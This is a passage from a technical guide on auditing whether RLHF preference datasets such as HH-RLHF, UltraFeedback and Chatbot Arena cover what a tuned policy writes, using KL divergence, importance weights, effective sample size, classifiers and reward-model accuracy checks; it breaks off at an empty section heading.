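| HH-RLHF, base (2022) | 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 red-team pairs | Crowdworkers | A 52-billion-parameter model before RL | About four turns, English |
| HH-RLHF, rejection-sampled (2022) | 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 red-team pairs | Crowdworkers | The best of several samples (usually 16) from that model | About four turns, English |
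| HH-RLHF, online (2022) | 22,000 helpfulness pairs | Crowdworkers | RL-tuned models, updated about weekly | About four turns, English |
| Stanford Human Preferences (2022) | 385,000 pairs | Reddit users' votes | People only | Reddit comments |
| UltraFeedback (2023), AI-labelled | 61,100 training pairs | GPT-4 | Several models | English |
| Chatbot Arena, early release (2023) | 33,000 conversations | Website visitors | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and many weaker models | One or more turns, several languages |
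| PRISM (2024) | Ratings by over 1,500 people | The people who wrote the prompts | 21 models | Several turns |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 pairs | Over 6,400 annotators | 17 models popular in August 2024 | 1,695 characters on average, 3.5 turns of context, 14 languages |

The older datasets remain in use. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists HH-RLHF among the best-known preference datasets, and Imai and colleagues train on it. A model tuned on HH-RLHF today learns from judgements of responses that models wrote in 2022 or earlier.

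Size is the easiest column to fill in and the least useful to an auditor. Even the count depends on the version of the dataset. The table gives the original figure for the TL;DR comparisons, but *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports 93,000 training pairs and 86,000 validation pairs. Many pairs also come from the same conversation. HH-RLHF's base part has about four comparisons per conversation, so its 44,000 helpfulness pairs cover only about 11,000 conversations.

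More pairs do not reliably make a better reward model either. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on samples of different sizes from four public datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs. Larger samples often did not improve scores and sometimes lowered them. The safety dataset SafeRLHF gave the best safety scores at every sample size, and training on 10,000 of its pairs worked better than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

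### Counting responses by source model

A dataset's paper may say only that the responses came from "a variety of policies", but Stiennon and colleagues listed how many pairs came from each combination of sources. Human-written reference summaries appear in 44% of the pairs and summaries from RL-tuned policies in 23%, but none of the summaries came from either of the two final policies.

The list also shows how close the data came to the final policies. One intermediate policy had a KL divergence of 19.0 from the supervised model, against 18.0 for the final policy of the same size. It generated 6.7% of all the responses. If those responses were spread evenly over the prompts, no summary could be more than about 15 times as likely under this policy as in the data. The data therefore cover the intermediate policy well. This is encouraging but indirect evidence about the final policy, because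 the two were trained against different reward models and may have moved a similar distance in different directions.

Labels on such responses are also less reliable. The most proficient annotators agreed with researchers about 85% of the time when comparing a supervised model's summary with the human reference, while the least proficient agreed with them about 65% of the time when comparing two samples from a single RL policy. Annotator proficiency explains part of that difference, but the researchers also agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the second type of comparison.

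HH-RLHF has a more serious gap, which is not visible in the combined total. Even a reward model trained on all three parts gets no labels for an RL-tuned model's replies to people trying to provoke harm. The online part supplies 14% of the 162,000 comparisons and includes no red-teaming. All but 2,000 of the red-team comparisons come from the base part, whose model had not been through RL.

The red-team conversations also continued from whichever reply the crowdworker found more harmful. By the third or fourth turn, the assistant in the transcript has often already gone along with the request. Many of these labels therefore concern prompts that a tuned policy rarely receives if it refuses at the first turn. Bai and colleagues believe this design made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommend that annotators choose the better reply instead.

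### What the collection rules leave out

Developers filter their data, and each filter removes some kind of response or disagreement. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues removed potentially unsafe prompts and responses, including illegal content and personal information. A reward model trained on this dataset alone would therefore have little basis for judging whether a dangerous request should be refused. Wang and colleagues also dropped a pair if any annotator considered neither response valid, or if annotators still disagreed strongly after outlying votes were removed. This is partly why annotators agree closely on the remaining pairs.

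The conversations in HelpSteer3-Preference are also partly artificial. The user messages come from people's logged conversations with ChatGPT. To avoid using ChatGPT's replies, Wang and colleagues had other models write new ones for the earlier turns, so a user's second message may respond to something no longer in the conversation. Such mismatches are rare in deployment.

Conversion into pairs can discard data too. UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, and the paired version matches the highest-scoring one with one of the other three, chosen at random. This drops half the responses, and no pair compares two of the weaker ones. HH-RLHF omits comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest available preference, so it contains few close comparisons.

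An inventory should also record how many people supplied most of the labels and how much they agreed. When Bai and colleagues first reviewed their workers, about 20 people had produced 80% of the data. Agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers averaged about 63%. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines the five most prolific annotators of the TL;DR comparisons. On 49% of pairs, at least one of the five disagreed with the majority, but each agreed with the majority at least 81% of the time. These annotators apparently share most of their preferences, and it is impossible to tell from the data how much of their remaining disagreement is stable taste and how much is inconsistency.

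### Reasons behind Arena votes

Metadata does not show why annotators preferred one response to another. Vodrahalli and colleagues tried to infer the reasons from the votes in the early Arena release. They kept 18,319 single-turn English conversations that had not ended in a tie, showed GPT-4o each pair of responses with the visitor's choice, and asked it for the likely reasons. This produced 4,469 distinct phrases, which GPT-4o grouped into 230 categories. Only 21 categories applied to at least 1% of the conversations, but together they included more than 89% of the phrases.

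Clarity was a reason in 48% of conversations, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%. (Most conversations had two reasons, so the figures total more than 100%.) To test the categories, Vodrahalli and colleagues gave 50 people 20 pairs each and asked why the original visitor had made their choice. The raters could tick several of six options: GPT-4o's reason for that pair, four reasons drawn from wider and wider parts of the dataset, and "other reason(s)". They ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" 8.35% of the time.

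Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that the 21 categories cover more than 90% of real human preferences, but their test can't support a claim that strong. The raters were guessing at strangers' motives, and their options included a reason written to fit the stranger's choice. Their answers show only that GPT-4o's explanations are plausible. A visitor who preferred a response for its confident tone might have cast the same vote as one who preferred it for its accuracy.

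There is better evidence that some of the categories capture something real. When Vodrahalli and colleagues used DPO to train models on the pairs labeled as decided by conciseness, responses became 60% shorter. But training on a category's pairs led to a significant improvement for only about 40% of categories, though some categories had few pairs.

Even if the reasons are correct, they explain only why a response won. To assess coverage, an auditor needs to know which kinds of response were compared. An auditor learns little about the conversations' content from "clarity", which applies to nearly half of them. The study's 21 topics are more useful, because an auditor can sort current users' prompts into the same topics. Health accounts for 3.5% of the Arena conversations. If it accounted for 20% of the prompts sent to a medical company's chatbot, the ratio of its share of prompts to its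 share of the Arena conversations would be about 6.

### Features that differ within a pair

A preference pair provides information only about how its two responses differ. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, call the features that vary within pairs *measurable preferences* and the features that predict annotators' choices *expressed preferences*. Measurable preferences are the ones relevant to coverage, and an auditor can find them without labels.

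The method converts each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then describes each difference using about four of 32 learned features. A language model names each feature based on pairs in which that feature is strong, and a second model checks the name against other pairs. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

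Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets, and the features captured about two-thirds of what a fine-tuned reward model could predict about annotators' choices. Some annotators in one dataset wrote down their reasons, and 60% of those reasons matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the signal in each of six datasets.

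In Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, even though many of the refused requests were toxic. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered the win rate by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets therefore has plenty of conflicting labels on refusals.

A small group of preference pairs can have a large effect on a reward model. Movva and colleagues trained one on Arena votes, and it scored 8.9% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other skills.

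Another of their findings shows how a gap in the prompts can lead to errors in a reward model. In Community Alignment, the dataset of opinions from annotators in five countries, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. Sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts where it came up. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, because most of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalise the subject even in answers to questions about it.

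Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a similar risk with agreement. They used a language model to grade how much responses in three datasets validated the user, and whether the user's claim deserved it. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 36% of the time and the less agreeable one 25% of the time. The gap was often largest where the user was right, but a dataset in which most users are right may still teach a reward model that agreement is good in general. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable response by 23 points, whereas annotators in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. An overall count of agreeable responses would miss this, so the auditor needs to count them separately for valid and invalid claims.

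Shen and colleagues used a much simpler measure, the similarity between the embeddings of the two responses in each pair. HH-RLHF has far more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback, probably because models of the same family wrote both responses. Choosing dissimilar pairs helped their smallest reward model, which had 350 million parameters, but made little difference for models of a billion parameters or more. Variety within pairs apparently helps only if the responses differ in ways that matter for the policy.

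Embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, which is important in many datasets. Movva and colleagues therefore removed prompts with objective answers, such as mathematics and code. For the remaining prompts, an auditor could extend the method by pairing the tuned policy's response to each prompt with a response from the dataset. The features of those pairs would describe, in words, how the policy's output differs from what annotators saw.

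### Reasoning, tools and agent work

Current models often reason at length before answering, call tools such as search engines, and carry out tasks with many steps. The datasets in the table contain chat replies, summaries and forum comments. The most recent, HelpSteer3-Preference, has responses from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, the month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Its responses average about 300 words, and the conversation before the final response never exceeds 2,000 words, so a reward model trained on it is trained on no examples of how people judge a summary of a 100-page contract.

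Its technical subsets come closest to current professional use. They contain 8,857 pairs about code and 4,918 about science, technology, engineering and mathematics, labelled by people with relevant work experience or degrees. The code responses are the longest in the dataset, but they average only 2,101 characters, the length of a snippet with an explanation. Later Arena data include newer models, such as Llama 4 Maverick (2025) in the release that Movva and colleagues studied. They also cite Copilot Arena (2025), which collects developers' preferences between code suggestions, as an example of pairwise comparison being used in specialised work.

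In one early case, the comparisons came from one kind of tool-using policy and training produced another. *WebGPT* (2021) describes an OpenAI model that browsed the web to answer questions, with a reward model trained on about 16,000 comparisons of answers. Most of those answers came from policies that imitated people, or from rejection sampling, which picks the best of several such answers. Rejection sampling against this reward model then worked better than RL. *WebGPT* suggests that the reward model may have been harder to exploit by rejection sampling than by RL because of where the comparisons came from, though it also notes that RL needs more tuning.

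Before comparing lengths, an auditor should establish which part of the output the reward model scores, because the preference data need to cover that part. It may be the whole transcript or only the final answer, in which case the data don't need to cover the hidden reasoning, however long it is. One label on a transcript with 40 tool calls shows which attempt annotators preferred, but not which calls accounted for that preference.

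Tool results also change the prompts. After a search, the policy continues from a context full of text that neither it nor the user wrote. The conversations in HelpSteer3-Preference contain nothing similar, so the policy's prompts differ more from the dataset's with every step an agent takes, even if each response is short and ordinary.

### AI judges and automatic checks

Developers no longer depend on human preferences for some of this output. Wang and colleagues note that RL with rule-based rewards has become common where a program can verify the answer, as in mathematics, logical reasoning and competitive programming. A test of whether code runs correctly applies equally to any model's responses, so it needs no labelled examples of similar responses. It does not measure other qualities, such as readability. With such tests in place, the preference data only have to cover the qualities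 that no program can check, such as the pace of a story.

AI judges are a less complete substitute. They can cheaply label responses from the current policy, but their errors may be concentrated on particular kinds of response. GPT-4, the judge for UltraFeedback, was 86% accurate on RewardBench. It also tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it, according to Wang and colleagues. If the tuned policy learned from GPT-4's outputs, this bias affects the responses that the policy produces most.

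The judge's instructions also matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as supportiveness and social harmony into grading rubrics, then trained a small Llama model with RL against them. After 1,000 training steps, rubrics that emphasised the value led to about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that suppressed it. They had selected values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the result in both directions. The inventory for an AI-labelled dataset should therefore include the judge's version and the full text of its rubric, which correspond to the annotator pool and guidelines of a human-labelled dataset.

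Mixing datasets makes the origin of labels harder to trace. Skywork-Preference (2024) combines earlier datasets, some labelled by people and some by language models. Tulu 3, an open training recipe, also uses a preference mixture. An auditor has to trace each component back to its own responses and labels, because an average over the mixture doesn't describe any one component. Components may not be interchangeable even if they share a purpose. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on HelpSteer3-Preference, and its accuracy fell substantially on HH-RLHF's helpfulness comparisons. Their reward models learned from a weaker model's labels, which may account for part of the drop.

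In May 2025, Wang and colleagues observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, even though they had the strongest models available to use as judges.

### Undisclosed collections

Outsiders can seldom inventory the preference data behind a leading commercial model. Shen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that technical reports on such models stress the quality of preference data but give few or no details about the datasets. Meta has published some figures for Llama 2, Llama 3 and the CharacterFlywheel chat models. HH-RLHF is public but includes no demographic information about its annotators.

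The most damaging omission is which models wrote the labelled responses. Without this information, anyone with access to a model can sample from its tuned policy but has nothing to compare the samples with. A developer could publish it without releasing any prompts or responses. Stiennon and colleagues' list of pairs by source model takes up about a page and contains no text from users or annotators.

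## Measuring how far the policy has moved from the data

Once an auditor knows which responses annotators compared, they can sample the tuned policy and measure how its responses differ. The samples should answer the dataset's prompts, so that the auditor does not mistake a difference in prompts for a difference in responses. They should also use the deployed model's sampling settings, because a lower temperature makes common wording more common. The table lists six measurements, roughly in order of the effort they require.

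| Measurement | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Length, formatting and refusal rates | The text alone | Content and correctness |
| Likelihood of the labelled responses | The policy's probabilities | Whether the data include what the policy writes |
| KL from the reference policy | Probabilities from both models | Any difference between the reference policy and the data |
| Importance weights and effective sample size | Probabilities from the models that wrote the data | Similarity between responses |
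| Classifier | Thousands of responses of each kind | Whether the differences matter |
| Embedding distance | An embedding model, and checks on what it represents | Small changes that make an answer wrong |

### Length, formatting and refusals

A script can count words, bullet points and refusals in thousands of responses within minutes. These counts reveal large shifts, whose direction is hard to guess from the dataset. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, ran DPO on several models with the same UltraFeedback pairs, relabelled by a small preference model. After one round, the answers of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, were more than twice as long as before, while those of Llama 3 were 17% shorter. After a second round on Zephyr's own samples, its answers were three times their original length.

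An average over all prompts can hide shifts on individual prompts. A policy that pads its answers to simple prompts and cuts short its answers to difficult ones may have the same mean length as the data. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) therefore standardised each response's length against the reference model's responses to the same prompt. SimPO, a variant of DPO that normalises for length, produced shorter answers than DPO on average, but its implicit reward rose with length about as steeply as DPO's.

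### Likelihood of the labelled responses

An auditor with access to the policy's probabilities can compare how likely it is to write a labelled response with how likely it is to write one of its own samples. Sun and colleagues did this for 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts. For each prompt, they took two responses from the dataset and two from the model, and compared each dataset response with each model response. They tested three starting models, each before training and after one round of DPO on either the dataset's pairs or the model's own. The model's own sample was more probable in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons.

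If both sets had come from the same distribution, the figure would be 50%. Part of the excess probably comes from the sampling settings. Sun and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and excluded unlikely tokens, which made the samples more probable than the model's unrestricted output. Training on the dataset's pairs did not reliably bring the models closer to its responses. The figure fell from 87.0% to 84.3% for Phi-2 but rose from 91.1% to 94.0% for Llama 3.

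A high win rate does not by itself indicate poor coverage. Suppose ten very different models each wrote a tenth of the labelled responses, and one of them is the policy under audit. Coverage is good, because no response is more than ten times as likely under the policy as in the data. Yet the policy's own samples would beat nearly all the responses from the other nine models and half of those from the policy itself, a win rate of about 95%. The win rate is high because the policy would be unlikely to write most of the labelled responses, but coverage depends on whether the data include what the policy does write.

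A gap in average log-probability between the labelled responses and the policy's own samples can also reflect a difference in how varied they are. The average of −log π(y | x) over labelled responses is H(μ) + KL(μ ‖ π), where H(μ), the entropy of the data distribution, measures how varied the responses are. Over the policy's own samples, the average is H(π). Suppose the two averages are 1.2 and 0.6 nats per token. If the data's entropy is 1.0, the divergence KL(μ ‖ π) is only 0.2 nats per token, and the other 0.4 arises because the data are more varied. Sun and colleagues call the data distribution "intractable", and without its probabilities an auditor cannot separate the two parts.

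### An implicit preference score for image models

*P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a related measurement for a model that answers questions about images. The researchers used an "implicit preference strength" score to compare human-feedback pairs from the RLHF-V dataset with two sets that the model generated itself.

| Pairs | Mean score | Standard deviation | Share below zero |
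|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF-V) | −58.5 | 147.1 | 68.3% |
| Self-generated, focus on a region | 12.4 | 25.6 | 8.5% |
| Self-generated, robustness to noise | 45.6 | 60.6 | 44.2% |

The score is apparently the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, under the model before tuning, which is how *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) defines "preference strength". A negative score means that the model was more likely to write the rejected response. Zhang and colleagues take the large negative mean as evidence of a severe gap between the human-feedback data and the policy, which would make DPO inefficient.

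The score is weak evidence of such a gap, because it depends only on how likely the two responses are relative to each other. If both were e⁵⁰⁰ times less likely, the score would not change. Two ordinary samples from the model, labelled at random, are as close to the policy as data can be, yet their expected score is zero. The self-generated sets probably have positive scores because of how Zhang and colleagues made the pairs. The model wrote the rejected responses after seeing an image with the relevant region erased or with noise added, so those responses should be less likely given the original image.

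Human corrections have the opposite effect. RLHF-V supplies corrected answers, and a model is unlikely to write a correction to its own mistake. A negative score on such a pair may just mean that the model can learn from it. The score's size suggests that it is summed over tokens, in which case length also affects it. If a chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one and each extra token has a log-probability of −1.2 nats, the extra length alone contributes −60. The score indicates how strongly DPO must reverse the model's existing preferences, but an auditor needs the probabilities of the individual responses to assess coverage.

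### Divergence from the reference policy

RL training software usually reports KL(π ‖ π₀), the divergence of the current policy from the reference policy. The simplest estimate averages log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over the policy's samples. This estimate is noisy and can be negative when the sample is small, although the true divergence is never negative. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) recommends an estimator that averages over all possible next tokens at each position instead of using only the sampled one. Both estimators are unbiased, and the recommended one never has higher variance.

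Both models' probabilities should come from the same software. *PipelineRL* (2025) notes that generation and training programs can give different probabilities for the same model because of quantisation (storing weights at lower precision) or details of the code. An auditor can check for this by computing the policy's probabilities for the same text in both programs and confirming that the log ratio is zero.

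Small shifts accumulate over a response. If the log ratio averages 0.05 per token, the policy makes its chosen tokens about 5% more likely. This adds up to 10 nats over 200 tokens, a typical ratio of about 22,000 (e¹⁰), and to 100 nats over 2,000 tokens. A policy that has merely learned to write longer answers will therefore show a larger total. Auditors should report the total, the average per token and the response length together.

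The average per token can also be misleading, because training may change only a few positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after two kinds of RL on mathematics. More than 83% of token positions had almost no divergence after one kind, and more than 98% after the other. In the 200-token example, all 10 nats could come from four tokens that each became about 12 times as likely. If those four tokens open the response with a refusal, the change matters far more than 200 slight changes of wording. An auditor can find such cases by listing the positions with the largest log ratios and reading the text around them.

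### From the reference policy to the data

KL from the reference policy equals KL from the data only if the reference policy wrote the data. In general,

KL(π ‖ μ) = KL(π ‖ π₀) + E_π[log π₀(y | x) − log μ(y | x)]

and the second term can have either sign. A large negative one occurs in OpenAI's summarisation data. The intermediate policy that was 19.0 nats from the supervised model also wrote some of the labelled responses, so it was probably no more than 2.7 nats (a ratio of 15) from the data. An auditor who had only the training log would have greatly overestimated the gap.

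The opposite error occurs when a different model wrote the data. KL from the reference policy is zero before the first training step, even though the policy is already far from the data. For example, the responses in Magpie-Air, one of the datasets Matrenok and colleagues used, came from a stronger model than the ones they trained. This distance was not harmful in itself. Most of the algorithms they tested did best on Magpie-Air with the stronger model's responses, but did best on UltraFeedback when the trained model's own samples replaced the dataset's responses.

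If several models wrote the data and an auditor can run all of them, the mixture is easy to compute. With w_k as the share of responses from model k,

μ(y | x) = Σ w_k μ_k(y | x)

as long as developers assigned models to prompts at random. More often, some of the sources are people or closed models that give no probabilities. An auditor can then leave those sources out of the sum without rescaling the remaining shares. This makes μ too small and the ratio π/μ too large, so the result is an upper bound on the true ratio. A low bound is good news, but a high one may only mean that the missing sources wrote similar responses.

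### Importance weights and effective sample size

The ratio π/μ for a labelled response is also its *importance weight*. Multiplying each labelled response by its weight lets an auditor estimate averages under the policy without new samples, and some methods train reward models on data weighted in this way. If a few weights are enormous, those responses determine the whole estimate. The *effective sample size* (ESS) expresses how much information remains:

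ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

Here w_i is the weight of response i. The ESS is n if all n weights are equal, and close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. For large samples, the usable share, ESS/n, approaches 1/E_μ[w²], the reciprocal of the mean ratio in single-policy concentrability. In the earlier example with three responses, the mean ratio was about 64, so the usable share is about 1.6%.

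*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that this share can never exceed exp(−KL(π ‖ μ)). A more specific figure requires an assumption about the weights. If their logarithms are normally distributed over the data with variance s², the mean logarithm must be −s²/2, because the weights average 1. The divergence is then s²/2 and the mean squared weight is exp(s²), so the usable share is exp(−2 KL(π ‖ μ)).

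| KL(π ‖ μ) in nats | Upper limit, exp(−KL) | Share with normal log weights, exp(−2 KL) | Effective number from 100,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 37% | 37,000 |
| 1 | 37% | 13.5% | 13,500 |
| 3 | 5.0% | 0.25% | 250 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 0.0045% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.0000002% (two in a billion) | Less than 1 |

These figures are for single responses. If a preference pair is two independent draws, its weight is the product of two ratios, so the usable share is squared. At 1 nat, the share falls from 13.5% to 1.8%.

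The normal assumption has some justification, because a response's log weight is a sum over many tokens, and such sums often have a roughly normal distribution. But at 10 nats, the mean squared weight comes mostly from responses whose log weights are about nine standard deviations above the mean, and no dataset is large enough to show whether the normal curve still holds that far into the tail. The curve may not hold even near the centre if changes at a few tokens account for most of the shift.

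The true share can be higher or lower than the normal formula suggests. If a policy stops producing 90% of the kinds of response in the data and keeps the rest in their old proportions, its divergence is 2.3 nats and its usable share is 10%, but the formula gives 1%. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives a case where the mean squared weight is infinite, which makes the usable share zero however small the KL divergence is. The divergence stays finite because it averages only the logarithms of the weights.

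The ESS may also overstate how much data an estimate needs. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the necessary number of samples is roughly exp(KL) when the log weights cluster around their mean under the policy. At 10 nats that is about 22,000 responses, whereas the formula for normal log weights implies 485 million for an effective sample size of 1. The 22,000 figure is imprecise, because normal log weights at 10 nats have a standard deviation of 4.5 nats, which changes the required number by a factor of almost 90 in either direction.

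### When the effective sample size is wrong

An ESS calculated from a dataset can be misleadingly high because the dataset lacks the responses that would lower it. In an example from Chatterjee and Diaconis, a million responses are equally common in the data, but the policy gives one of them half the time and spreads the rest of its probability evenly. A sample of 50,000 labelled responses has a 95% chance of missing that one. If it does, every weight in the sample is ½ and the calculated ESS is the full 50,000, although the true usable share is about four in a million.

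The mean weight reveals the problem in this example. Weights average 1 over the whole data distribution, so a sample mean of ½ shows that half of the policy's probability lies on responses missing from the sample. An auditor can calculate this mean only if the weights are known exactly, not just up to a constant factor. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking that the largest weight is a small share of the total, for example below 1%. They acknowledge that this check fails in this example, where all the sampled weights are equal.

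Errors in the estimated data distribution can be just as damaging. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) describes an attempt to use the records of 44,894 patients to evaluate a learned policy for stroke treatment. The effective sample size was 93.6 patients, or 0.21%, well below the 10% that the paper cites as a common minimum. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴, so the mean weight was at least 20 billion, when it should have been about 1. Sampling noise is very unlikely to produce a mean that large, so the estimated probabilities of the recorded treatments were probably wrong.

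Developers avoid this problem in RL training, where they often reuse responses from a slightly older version of the policy. They know which model wrote each response and can save its log-probability when it is generated. Even then, *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) reports that a few responses can dominate an update. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) finds that a collapse in ESS makes updates much noisier. Saving log-probabilities with preference data would take little effort and would spare later auditors from reconstructing μ.

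A reward model can learn from more of the data than a low ESS suggests, because importance weights don't account for what it can learn from similar responses. For Song and colleagues' DPO-trained summarisation models, the usable share would have been effectively zero if the reference policy had written the data, yet GPT-4 often preferred those models' summaries.

### Classifiers

When nobody knows the source models' probabilities, an auditor can train a classifier to distinguish labelled responses from policy samples. Given equal numbers of each, an ideal classifier assigns a response the probability

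c(x, y) = π(y | x) / [π(y | x) + μ(y | x)]

of having come from the policy. The ratio π/μ is then c/(1 − c), with no need to know μ. In the example with three responses, the ideal classifier gives response C a probability of 98.8%, which corresponds to its ratio of 80, and is right 92.5% of the time overall.

The classifier's accuracy on held-out prompts gives a lower bound on the shift. If accuracy is a, at least 2a − 1 of the policy's probability would have to move to other responses for the two distributions to match. At 80% accuracy, at least 60% would have to move. An accuracy near 50% is less informative, because a better classifier might have found a difference.

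High accuracy may have a trivial cause. If the policy ends every summary with "Thanks!" and the labelled summaries never do, a classifier can reach 100% from that word alone. The auditor should remove such markers, match the two sets for length and retrain the classifier. If accuracy falls to 55%, most of the detectable difference was superficial. A second classifier, trained to separate two random halves of the dataset, should score about 50%. If it does not, the procedure has a flaw, such as near-identical responses in both the training and the test set.

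The classifier's estimates of very large ratios are unreliable, because a few thousand labelled responses cannot show whether a missing kind of response has a frequency of one in 100,000 or one in a billion. The classifier is more useful for ranking policy samples. Those with the highest values of c are least like the data, and reading a hundred of them can show what has changed.

### Distances between embeddings

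Embedding distances account for similarity between responses, while importance weights do not. The auditor embeds every response and measures the distance from each policy sample to a labelled response picked at random from the same prompt's pair. The distance between the two responses in each labelled pair serves as a baseline. If 5% of labelled pairs exceed some distance but 40% of policy samples do, many of those samples are unusual by the dataset's standard and are good candidates for new labels. The baseline is strict for a dataset such as HH-RLHF, where the two responses in a pair are often nearly identical.

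Comparing responses to the same prompt matters because embeddings mostly represent the subject. The distance between the average embedding of the data and that of the policy's output could be close to zero even if every answer had changed in tone.

Computing embedding distances takes little compute, so most of the work is checking what they represent. "The total is 91" and "The total is 81" have similar embeddings, but at most one of them is correct. A translation may also be far from the original in some embedding spaces even though an annotator would judge the two alike. Activations from the reward model's last layer are a natural alternative, because the reward model computes its score from them. However, they have the same flaws as the reward model, such as failing to separate accuracy from length.

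### Rare outputs

All these averages can miss a rare but dangerous change. If instructions for making a weapon appear in one labelled response in 10 million but one policy sample in 1,000, that 10,000-fold increase adds less than 0.01 nats to KL(π ‖ μ) and at most 0.05 percentage points to a classifier's accuracy. Importance weights don't solve the problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the sample size needed to estimate a rare event's frequency depends on the divergence between the policy's responses *within that event* and the data. In this example, that divergence is at least 16 nats, which means about 10 million labelled responses are needed.

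Auditors can look for a rare kind of response by sampling the policy directly. If the policy produces it an average of once per 1,000 responses, 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, provided that the prompts are typical of those that produce it. If it doesn't appear in 3,000 samples, its true frequency is probably below one in 1,000, which may still be too high for a model with millions of users. For dangerous kinds of response, auditors should therefore choose prompts likely to provoke them, count the results by category and compare the counts with the number of labelled examples.

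## Testing the reward model on what the policy writes

Whether a policy does harm by moving away from its data depends on whether the reward model still scores the new responses correctly, so a long move can be harmless and a short one can do damage. After measuring the distance, an auditor therefore has to check the scores. The simplest check is to measure the reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses that the tuned policy wrote. An auditor can also track the reward model's score alongside a more trusted one during training and look for the point where they diverge.

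### Accuracy on the policy's own pairs

For each of several hundred prompts, the auditor samples two responses from the tuned policy and asks trusted annotators which is better. The reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. The auditor compares this figure with the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs from its own preference dataset. The annotators should follow the dataset's original guidelines, because the effect of different guidelines could look like a failure of the reward model.

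Suppose the reward model is right on 1,500 of 2,000 held-out pairs (75%) and on 260 of 400 policy pairs (65%). The standard error of a proportion p measured on n pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 1.0 points for the first figure and 2.4 for the second. The standard error of the difference is √(1.0² + 2.4²) = 2.6 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 10-point drop extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 5 to 15 points. With only 100 policy pairs, it would run from about 0.5 to 19.5 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 75% to 65%, the auditor needs about 330 pairs from each source, and for a drop from 75% to 70%, about 1,250. These figures assume independent pairs, so each pair should have its own prompt.

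Noisy labels make the measured drop in accuracy smaller than the true drop. If annotators pick the truly better response with probability q, and their mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's, a reward model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of aq + (1 − a)(1 − q). At q = 0.75, a fall in true accuracy from 90% to 70% is measured as a fall from 70% to 60%. Two annotators should label each pair independently, so that the auditor knows how much agreement is possible on pairs this close in quality.

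Further training depends on how the reward model compares samples from the policy, so the auditor should test it on pairs of those samples. But if every policy response now ends with "Thanks!", these pairs can't reveal whether the reward model overrates that ending. The auditor should therefore also pair policy samples with responses from the reference policy, which doesn't add "Thanks!".

Accuracy is not very sensitive to errors in a reward model's training labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping the labels on a random share of the pairs. With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The average margin between the scores of chosen and rejected responses was more sensitive, halving at 16% swapped labels for one model and 33% for a larger one.

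RL uses the size of the scores as well as their order, so the auditor should also check calibration. A reward model is calibrated if its predicted chance of ranking pairs correctly matches its accuracy. For example, it should correctly rank 90% of the pairs for which it predicts a 90% chance of being right. The *expected calibration error* sorts pairs into bins by predicted chance and averages the gap between prediction and accuracy across the bins.

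If an answer key exists, developers can check the reward model's score for every response during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for a judge whose reward is its estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. Over 25,600 samples per run from a changing policy, the judge's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, so the policy had not found many answers that the judge overrated. Most preference data have no answer key, so the auditor has to pay for labels.

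### Supported and unsupported responses

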